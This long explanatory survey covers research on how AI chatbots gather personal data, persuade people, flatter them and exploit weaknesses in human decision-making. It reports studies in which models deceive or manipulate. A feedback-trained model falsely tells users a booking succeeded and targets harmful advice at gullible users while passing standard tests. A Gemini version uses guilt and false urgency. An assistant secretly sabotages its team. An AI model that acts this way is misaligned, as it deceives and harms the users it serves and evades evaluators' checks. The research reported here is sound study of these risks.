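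Records of real people's behaviour don't label the beliefs and desires behind it, and the same behaviour usually fits several combinations of the two. A woman who walks past her usual café may think it is closed, or she may no longer want coffee. Someone who only wants to predict whether she will walk past again tomorrow hardly needs to know which, but the café's owner does, because telling her that it is open will bring her back only if she thought it was closed.

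### What people tell chatbots

An AI that wants to know why she stopped coming could ask her. People tell chatbots a great deal without much prompting. Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages in their collection. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found personal health data in 21% of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from the same four countries. In the most extreme case in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), the researchers correctly inferred 15 of 21 personal attributes from one exchange about mental health.

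Chatbots may also keep what they learn about users. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT had saved more than 95% of the notes it stores about users for later conversations without an explicit request. It sometimes recorded a temporary symptom as a lasting diagnosis, so someone who once asked about a few nights of poor sleep could end up with a record of chronic insomnia. Any system that relied on the notes would repeat the mistake.

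A chatbot can also be used to draw out personal information. In simulated conversations, Staab and colleagues showed that a chatbot with a hidden purpose could steer apparently harmless talk towards private details. Xiao Zhan and colleagues tested the idea with 502 real participants in 2025. Chatbots designed to collect personal data obtained significantly more of it than ordinary ones. A friendly, sympathetic manner worked best, drawing out more data without making people feel that their privacy was at much greater risk. People therefore can't reliably judge how much they are revealing by how much risk they feel. Limits on what a service may store or infer would protect users even when they do not notice that a chatbot is seeking their data.

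### Testing for recognition

None of this reveals a fact that someone is determined to keep secret, but a concealed-information test looks for signs that the person recognises it. Suppose a thief has taken a silver watch, and the police have kept that detail out of the news. An examiner shows a suspect a series of objects that includes the watch, while scalp electrodes record a brain response called the P300. This is a change in voltage that appears about a third of a second or more after a person notices something rare and meaningful. The watch should stand out only for the thief. With five objects, an innocent person has a one-in-five chance of responding most strongly to the watch. Their chance of responding most strongly to the correct item on six such questions in a row is 1 in 15,625.

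The test cannot extract an unknown secret, because the examiner has to include the right answer among the options. A positive result also doesn't show how the person came to recognise the item, since a witness would recognise the watch too. The test can also miss a thief who grabbed a bag in the dark and might not recognise the watch. In a small 2004 experiment, J. Peter Rosenfeld and colleagues found that teaching people to beat the test cut the detection rate from 82% to 18%, although researchers have since developed versions that are harder to beat.

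Consumer EEG headsets could allow a weaker form of the test outside a laboratory. In 2012 Ivan Martinovic and colleagues used brain responses from an inexpensive gaming headset to narrow down private facts such as where a wearer lived or banked. The recordings reduced uncertainty about these facts by roughly 15 to 40% compared with random guessing. Headset makers could guard against this by sending apps only the commands they need, such as "move left", and keeping the raw recording on the device.

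## Changing beliefs through conversation

In trials with more than 100,000 participants, a few minutes of text chat with an AI moved people's political opinions further than expert human persuaders could, but most of the effect disappeared within months. Researchers know much less about what happens when someone talks to the same chatbot every day for a year.

### How to read a persuasion trial

In a typical trial, people rate how much they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns them to groups at random. The treatment group talks to a chatbot that argues for the statement, while the control group talks to one about something neutral. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. Because chance decided who joined which group, a clear difference between the final ratings is probably due to the persuasion:

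effect = average final rating (treatment) − average final rating (control)

Suppose both groups start at 45 and the treatment group ends at 57. The control group ends at 47, perhaps because answering the question made some people think about it. The effect is then 10 percentage points, not 12.

An average shift of ten points on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone moved ten points, or that one person in five moved 50 points and the rest didn't move. It doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides, since someone who goes from 20 to 30 still disagrees. Relative figures can make a difference sound more dramatic. If one chatbot shifts views by 10 points and another by 8, the first is 25% more persuasive, but the difference is only 2 points. To find out whether an effect lasts, researchers contact the same people again weeks or months later.

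### Opinions about candidates and policies

In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. The participants were more than 2,300 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles (*Voters can be rapidly swayed by AI chatbots*, 2025). In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points.

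AFP's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reported that, after talking with a chatbot, about one respondent in ten in Canada and Poland and one in 25 in the United States changed how they said they would vote. A third of the American effect remained after a month. Myers and Rosenbluth (2025), in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, put the effect of a conversation at roughly four times that of television adverts from recent American presidential elections. The chatbots had these effects even though participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes. However, the researchers measured voting intentions, not actual votes.

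In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. They ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points. Among models that commercial developers had finished training in their own ways, size made no reliable difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. Post-training, the training developers do after a model has learned from its initial mass of text, therefore seems to matter more than size.

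The team also trained models to persuade. It trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the effect of freely available models. One of them, small enough to run on a laptop, became about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. The commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

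Telling a model to supply facts and evidence also increased its effect, to 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers simply told it to be as persuasive as it could. Some techniques from political psychology did worse than the simple instruction, including deep canvassing, in which the persuader encourages people to talk about their own experiences. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would achieve 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had initially disagreed.

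### AI against skilled persuaders

Comparisons between AI and human persuaders are easy to get wrong. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than human advocates, but the humans appeared in videos of a minute or less, while the chatbots could answer objections. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used paid human persuaders but did not test whether top professionals would have done better.

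The four experiments that Clark described are a stronger test. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026) matched 6,923 people with AI or human persuaders in live text chats, without telling them which they had. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves, and the best human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

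| Persuader | Preparation | Effect on opinions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen crowd workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Best crowd workers from a tournament of 1,154 | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Championship debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 |
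| AI | Instruction to provide information | About 13 |

None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. Of the participants who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which stronger models have since replaced.

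Much of the AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote an average of 294 words per message in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. The chat software also kept people from pasting in prepared text, as a real campaigner could. The gap might shrink in a spoken conversation, because 294 words take about two minutes to say. A friend or family doctor might also do better than these strangers did.

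### Many claims, true or false

The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive each group was. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans in these experiments, although Liu, Salvi and colleagues had linked AI's advantage to emphatic language.

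The evidence that the claims themselves persuade people is weaker than the evidence about speed, because Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues randomly assigned the limit on length and pace, but not the number of claims. Longer, faster messages also made people feel better understood and enjoy the conversation more. Even if the claims do persuade people, we don't know whether each one adds a little, whether a longer list is more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person, or whether people just take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

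Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

This helps explain why a model can be more persuasive but less accurate. In the earlier work by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 62% of the claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Perhaps it ran out of good evidence and used bad evidence instead. The false claims themselves didn't seem to add to its persuasiveness, since another model that was told to fabricate information made more of them but was no more persuasive.

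Research on conspiracy theories tests the role of truth more directly. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. A short conversation with GPT-4, which responded to that evidence, reduced belief by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to theories about current events.

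An AI can also promote conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued in favour. These figures compare belief before and after the conversation rather than against a control group, because the team relied on earlier studies showing that belief hardly changes in control groups. Large changes were more common towards the truth, with 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moving at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

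The last experiment used newer models with their standard safeguards. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when instructed to promote a theory. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points.

A simple instruction to use only accurate arguments also limited the harm. It reduced how much the standard GPT-4o raised belief from 11.9 points to 4.6, but barely changed how much the model lowered belief. The remaining effect came partly from true facts that the model had selected to suggest a false conclusion. A fact-checker checking each claim separately would miss this kind of deception.

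### Do manipulative tactics help?

Google DeepMind tested one of its own models for manipulation in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The study had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India consider a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal and instructions to use tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. Others talked to a version with the same goal but without those instructions. A third group read cards that favoured one side.

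In the policy conversations, the tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version told to use them and 8.8% of replies from the other. Both versions generally changed beliefs more often than the cards did, but the researchers detected no difference between the two. In the other subjects, the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening people's existing views about investments and at reversing their preferences between supplements. Counting manipulative phrases is therefore a poor way to measure a system's influence.

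Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries on most measures, so a test in one country may not predict what happens elsewhere. The funds and supplements were fictitious, and participants risked only a small bonus.

### Personal data and trust

Using personal data to tailor arguments to individuals has so far made AI only slightly more persuasive, although many people fear this use of their data. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave models information such as a person's age, politics and reasons for their current opinion. This increased the persuasive effect by an average of 0.43 points, and no method of personalising the messages added more than one point.

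*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) appeared to find a larger benefit from personal data. In debates involving 900 people, GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. The article originally reported that GPT-4 also did significantly better with the data than without them. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The personalised version still scored higher, but the difference could easily have been chance (P = 0.07).

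Other results are mixed. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found no advantage from tailoring GPT-4's messages. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people rated messages matched to their political ideology as more persuasive, and were willing to donate about two dollars more out of a hundred for each standard deviation more liberal they were. Rating a message as persuasive is weaker evidence of persuasion than a change of mind.

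These studies mostly tailored messages to a few facts or questionnaire scores. A chatbot with a year of someone's private conversations would have far more information about them, but nobody has run that trial. Even without stored data, a chatbot can tailor a conversation to some extent by responding to each objection. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that conversations were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear benefit from interaction, but their study was much smaller.

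Persuading someone may not require a detailed understanding of their mind. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) compared the model o3 with human persuaders, sometimes without telling the persuader what the listener knew and valued. It concluded that a model can persuade without planning around what the listener knows and wants.

Trust has a clearer effect. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, although frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. Warning participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. Those who saw the warning also wrote more and argued back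 more.

AI can persuade people even if they do not regard it as especially objective. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs even when participants thought they were talking to a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concluded that chatbots succeed despite being seen as AI.

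### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's opinion and getting them to act are different tasks. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which AI systems asked a total of 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

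The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions, but the worst of eight for getting people to sign the petition. Helping people plan exactly how they would act, or asking for a small commitment before a larger one, got more people to sign. The researchers found no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing, but the first experiment compared only 15 versions of the AI, too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The AI mainly changed the opinions of people who did not already support the petition, while its effect on signing was mainly among people who did, so it was often getting people to do something they already favoured.

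In the last of the experiments against skilled humans, the AI also persuaded people to donate more money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by only 7 pence, even though their firm had spent years fundraising for the charity.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested whether a chatbot could steer shoppers toward sponsored products. One product in five was sponsored, so about 20% of people would have picked one by chance. When the chatbot actively promoted the sponsored products, 61.2% did. Labelling the products as sponsored and warning people in advance lowered this only to 55.5%.

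### Higher stakes, unwilling listeners and the passage of time

Signing a petition and giving away a few pence are small acts. No one has shown in a trial that a chatbot can get people to empty their savings or betray an employer, and an ethical trial could not try to cause such harm. The petition results suggest that we should not use studies of opinions to estimate how likely this is.

Participants in these trials also agreed to talk and were paid for it, whereas political campaigns have to find willing listeners. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported that one American firm had sent more than 3 million texts in the 2026 campaign and held about 35,000 conversations, or about one for every 86 texts. If each conversation moved someone by 10 points, the average effect per text would be about 0.12 points.

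A chatbot that people already use does not have this problem. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a man in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot told him it should not try to manipulate his views or tell him how to vote. The chatbot's maker decides whether it behaves that way, and the man would have had few ways to detect a subtle preference.

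Outside a trial, people also hear opposing arguments, which can undo persuasion. In the conspiracy experiments, after the AI had persuaded people to believe a theory, a second conversation correcting the AI's false claims reduced their belief below its starting level. The correction came immediately and from a source they had just been talking to, so a rebuttal that arrives weeks later might reduce belief less.

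Even without a rebuttal, most of the effect fades. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. A single conversation therefore seems a poor way to change someone permanently. Repeated conversations might maintain or strengthen the effect, but these trials did not test that.

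### Flattery and emotional dependence

People who use a chatbot every day may come to rely on it, which gives it influence that a stranger in a ten-minute trial lacks. In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most tended to end up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way round.

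The causal evidence about flattery is better. Chatbots often agree with users or praise them when they should not. Researchers call this sycophancy, and training on users' approval may encourage it. In experiments that Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026, people discussed personal conflicts with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted that version more and were more willing to use it again, so an honest chatbot would be at a disadvantage if users could choose between the two.

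### Delusions during heavy use

Since 2025, doctors and journalists have described people who developed delusions while using chatbots heavily. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" for psychotic symptoms that start or worsen during such use. The term does not imply that the chatbot caused the symptoms. Most cases begin with ordinary use and develop gradually, as the chatbot affirms increasingly unusual beliefs.

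Doctors have documented some cases in detail. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Drugs had triggered his episode. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old with a first episode of psychosis who improved little after six weeks of medication, while spending most evenings alone with an AI. When he first came to the clinic, he believed that online media were sending him coded messages.

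The largest collection, *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), covers 185 reports that users, relatives and friends sent to a support group. The researchers judged that 102 of the reports described delusions, most often the belief that the AI was conscious. In 50 of those 102, the chatbot had reportedly endorsed the person's beliefs. Some reports described lost jobs or relationships, and four described a suicide. The researchers could not verify the accounts, which came only from people who wanted to report harm, so the collection does not show how common such cases are.

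It can't show that chatbots caused them either. About 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If psychotic disorders begin in roughly 25 of every 100,000 people a year, a typical rate, about 225,000 of those users would develop one each year even if chatbots had no effect. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that patients have long built delusions around the technology of their time, including radio and television. But unlike a radio, a chatbot replies to the patient and can add new details to the delusion.

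*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) gives two possible explanations for delusions among chatbot users. The user and the chatbot may strengthen each other's false beliefs, as each endorsement makes the user more certain and the next claim more extreme. Alternatively, the illness may run much the same course whatever the chatbot writes. Transcripts full of agreement fit both explanations, because they do not show what the person would have believed if the chatbot had disagreed. Contradicting someone's delusions often fails to change them.

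A sudden change in a chatbot's behavior offers a partial test because it affects millions of users at once. In April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. It also expanded ChatGPT's memory of past conversations that month. Morrin and colleagues found that most of the harms in their collection began between April and September of that year. But only 86 of the reports gave a date, and the number of chatbot users was also growing.

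## Searching for inputs that steer people

GPT-4o began flattering its users more after an April 2025 update, though OpenAI had not designed it to. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used in training, and users sometimes give agreeable answers better ratings. A system can learn to influence people by trying many things and keeping whatever gets the desired response, even if nobody understands why it works. Researchers have run similar searches on people's choices in simple games, and on models of the brain areas that handle vision and language.

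### Influence by trial and error

Such a search is a closed loop, in which each response helps the system choose its next input, such as a message or an image. Researchers call the rule for choosing inputs a policy, written π. The designer defines a reward r, a number that is high when the person does what the designer wants. The system then looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over T rounds:

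π* = arg max_π E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

An online shop could use this method to choose the text beside a product, with a reward of 1 for a sale and 0 for no sale. If "only two left" sells more than "free delivery", the policy shifts towards it. When each visit is a separate round, a standard way to update the policy is to follow this gradient:

∇J = E[r ∇log π(a)]

J is the expected reward and a is the input the system chose. The term ∇log π(a) is the direction in which to change the policy to make that input more likely, and the reward determines the size of the step. Nothing in the formula represents the shopper's reasons, so the system could exploit a fear of missing out without having any concept of fear.

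This method needs a lot of attempts. Suppose one message persuades 10% of people to sign up and another persuades 11%. By the usual statistical standards, a test needs about 15,000 people per message to detect the difference reliably. A popular website has enough visitors for that, but one person won't read 30,000 messages. A system trying to steer one person therefore has to learn mostly from other people or practise on a model that stands in for that person, such as the simulated participants described earlier.

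### An adversary that practised on a model of human choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested the second approach on three simple games. For each game, they trained a recurrent neural network with at most ten units on records of people playing, so that it could predict a player's next choice from the earlier ones. They then trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against the network, which was much faster than practising on people. Finally, the adversary played against new human participants.

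In the first game, players chose between two squares 100 times and saw a smiling face whenever their choice earned a reward. Before each turn, the adversary secretly decided which squares would give a reward. Its goal was to get players to choose one particular square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so neither was better overall. The researchers built the network from the choices of 484 earlier players. The adversary then faced 157 new players, who chose the target 70% of the time.

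In simulated games, the adversary began by rewarding the target square often. Once a player had settled on the target, it assigned rewards to the other square on turns when the player was unlikely to choose it, so most of those rewards went unseen. If the player chose the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. The researchers had not programmed any of these tactics.

The second game tested self-control. Players had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one, which made up a tenth of the 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, and it received no information about how each player was doing. The 139 people who faced its sequence averaged 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 for a random order. It had moved more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes, but kept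 them spread out enough that players did not become alert to them.

In the third game, which involved trust, a player received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest any part of it with the adversary. The researchers tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. When rewarded for its own earnings, the adversary learned to repay generously at first, less once players were investing more, and nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid random amounts. Another version, trained to equalise the two players' earnings, narrowed the gap between them. The same search method could therefore find ways to exploit people or treat them fairly, depending on the reward.

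The adversary did better against the network than against people. In the squares game, the network chose the target 76.4% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people they tested may have differed from those in the training data. More generally, they point out that the network learned from ordinary games, but an adversary creates unusual situations, in which the network's predictions may be wrong.

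A hand-designed rule can also produce this result, without searching with a learned model. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, entered a rule called RaCaS in a competition based on the same game. It gave the target square rewards in a regular pattern with gradually widening gaps, and broke the pattern whenever the player tried the other square. Players chose the target 69.8% of the time. The bias cost them money, since those who divided their choices fairly evenly found an average of 28 rewards, while the rest found 24.6.

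| Method of assigning rewards | Tested on | Target chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary trained on the network that predicts human choices | The same network | 76.4% |
| Adversary trained on the network that predicts human choices | 157 people | 70% |
| Adversary trained on Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm | The network that predicts human choices | 58.1% |
| RaCaS, designed by hand | 262 people | 69.8% |

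The third row shows that tactics effective on one kind of learner may not work well on another. The competition's organisers concluded in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) that schedules based on mathematical models of choice worked best, which seems to contradict RaCaS's success. Both results could be right if the organisers compared only schedules fixed in advance, because RaCaS reacted to each choice.

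Researchers can sometimes work out afterwards why a search succeeded. *Attractor Inversion* fitted a network of only four units to people's choices and examined how adversaries affected it. In the squares game, the adversaries significantly changed only the states the network settled into after unrewarded choices. This fits the tactic of hiding the other square's rewards, since players who tried that square usually got nothing.

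A similar method can disrupt a group. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an AI assistant secretly worked against the human team it had joined. It learned to predict how team members' trust in each other would change and used those predictions to make the group's decisions worse. The attack worked whether the model of trust was based on earlier research or fitted to data.

These experiments used small, repetitive tasks with little at stake. A player has no reason to prefer one of two identical squares, so a small influence can change which one they pick. The results don't show how much harder it would be to change the choice of someone who has a settled preference.

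### Training a language model to win approval

Developers of language models already run a search of this kind. In post-training, they have a model write replies, score the replies, and adjust the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. If the scores come from users, the training favours anything users approve of, including false statements they cannot check.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the danger with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and now outdated model. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error. Users could not see the error and tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In another scenario, users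 told a therapy chatbot they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. The chatbot learned to encourage them because those users rated encouraging replies highly.

The team then changed the therapy scenario so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and gave harmful advice only to them, while treating the other 98% appropriately. Its scores on standard tests of flattery and toxic language did not change. Averaging over all users could easily hide this behaviour.

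Filtering the training data only partly solved the problem. When another model removed harmful conversations from the data in the booking scenario, the trained model stopped lying about bookings. Instead, it learned to avoid poor ratings by talking users out of travelling, which the filter did not detect. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

All the users were simulated, and the team had designed them to be exploitable. The experiments show that training can find and use such weaknesses when they exist, but they don't measure how common those weaknesses are among the public.

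According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI thought that a new training signal based on users' ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check, but it could not say how much each change had contributed.

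Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it. The trial relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the training, so it was badly suited to detecting a model that had become too good at getting high ratings. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

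### How training amplifies a small bias

Most developers do not train a model directly on each rating. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model to predict which of two replies people will prefer, then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the usual objective:

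maximise E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(x, y) is the score of reply y to prompt x. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀, and a larger β makes the penalty weaker. The solution is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(β r(x, y))

so training multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and that agreeing always scores one point more than correcting the mistake. With β = 1, the trained model will agree 40% of the time, and with β = 2 it will agree 65% of the time. If correcting the mistake scores higher, the same training makes agreement rarer.

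Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For roughly 30 to 40% of these prompts, the models scored replies that agreed with the user higher on average than replies that corrected the user. The team then had a language model write several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of replies increased, the chosen reply became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the others.

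People's own preferences for agreement may be weaker than this suggests. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human judgements. In data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the other in 28.4% of cases, less agreeable in 19.8%, and equally agreeable in the rest. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right and agreeing was therefore appropriate. A reward model trained on such data could still learn to favour agreement in general.

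Flattery can also increase without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user just before their question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. A chatbot that remembers its users may therefore be more likely to tell them what they want to hear.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of small open models to find out when in training sycophancy appears. The versions that had learned only from text all shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted further if the suggestion came from a professor. But they mostly kept their answers when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Versions with later training gave in more often. These included versions that had been trained to imitate example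 answers but not yet trained on preferences, so training on preferences can't be the only cause.

Sycophancy is widespread. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When given stories from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. In the conversations about personal conflicts described earlier, people who talked to the flattering model felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In a separate experiment, telling people that a reply came from an AI did not detectably reduce its effect.

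Flattery mainly pushes people further in the direction they already favour. A developer who wanted to move them in another direction would need to reward the model for something other than approval. In the persuasion trials described earlier, choosing replies for their predicted effect on opinions made freely available models only slightly more persuasive. Approval is probably easier to optimise than persuasion, because users constantly supply ratings and rarely resist being agreed with.

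### Stimuli designed with a model of the brain

A search can target brain activity instead of behaviour. Software can test millions of candidate inputs on an encoding model, which predicts the brain's response, and show only the most promising to a person or an animal. If the model is a neural network, the software can also calculate how changing each pixel of an image would affect the predicted response, and use this to improve the image step by step.

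In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo did this with monkeys. They recorded from electrodes in V4, a brain area that responds to shapes and textures, and fitted a network to predict each site's response to an image. The software then created images designed to activate chosen sites as strongly as possible. On average, the sites responded about 40% more strongly to these images than to natural ones. The researchers also tried to activate one site while keeping its neighbours quiet. One way to write that goal is

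x* = arg max_x [f_target(x) − λ f_others(x)]

where x is an image, each f is a predicted response, and λ sets how much it matters to keep the other sites quiet. They succeeded for many sites but not all.

The same year, Carlos Ponce and colleagues showed that a search can work without an encoding model. Their software generated images, measured how strongly each one activated a neuron in a monkey's brain, and combined the best into a new generation. For some neurons, the images came to resemble parts of faces. The method required showing the monkey many images and using electrodes in its brain for feedback.

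Greta Tuckute and colleagues applied the method to language in 2024. Five people read 1,000 sentences in an fMRI scanner, and the researchers used the scans to fit an encoding model based on GPT-2 XL, an early language model. They then searched about 1.8 million sentences for those the model predicted would produce the strongest or weakest response in the brain's language areas. In new participants, whose scans had not been used to fit the model, the sentences chosen to increase activity raised it by about 86% compared with ordinary sentences, and those chosen to suppress it lowered it by about 98%.

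Those figures measure activity in the language areas. Drive sentences tended to be surprising or oddly constructed, while suppress sentences were simple and predictable. The experiment was not designed to change what anyone believed or did, and a sentence that is difficult to process is not necessarily persuasive. Bashivan and colleagues likewise did not show that driving a site in V4 made a monkey do anything. To steer behaviour this way, a system would have to know which pattern of activity leads to the desired act and how to produce that pattern through the senses.

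### Image changes that alter what people see

An attacker who knows the internal settings of a program that recognises objects can calculate a change to a photograph, often too slight for people to notice, that makes the program label a vase as a cat. If human vision had the same weakness, someone could change what people see without their knowledge.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues found that people are slightly sensitive to such changes. Participants saw two altered copies of the same picture and had to say which looked more like a cat, for example, although neither looked much like one. They chose the copy altered towards "cat" more often than chance would predict, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. But this was a small bias in a forced choice, and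 the same changes affected machines far more.

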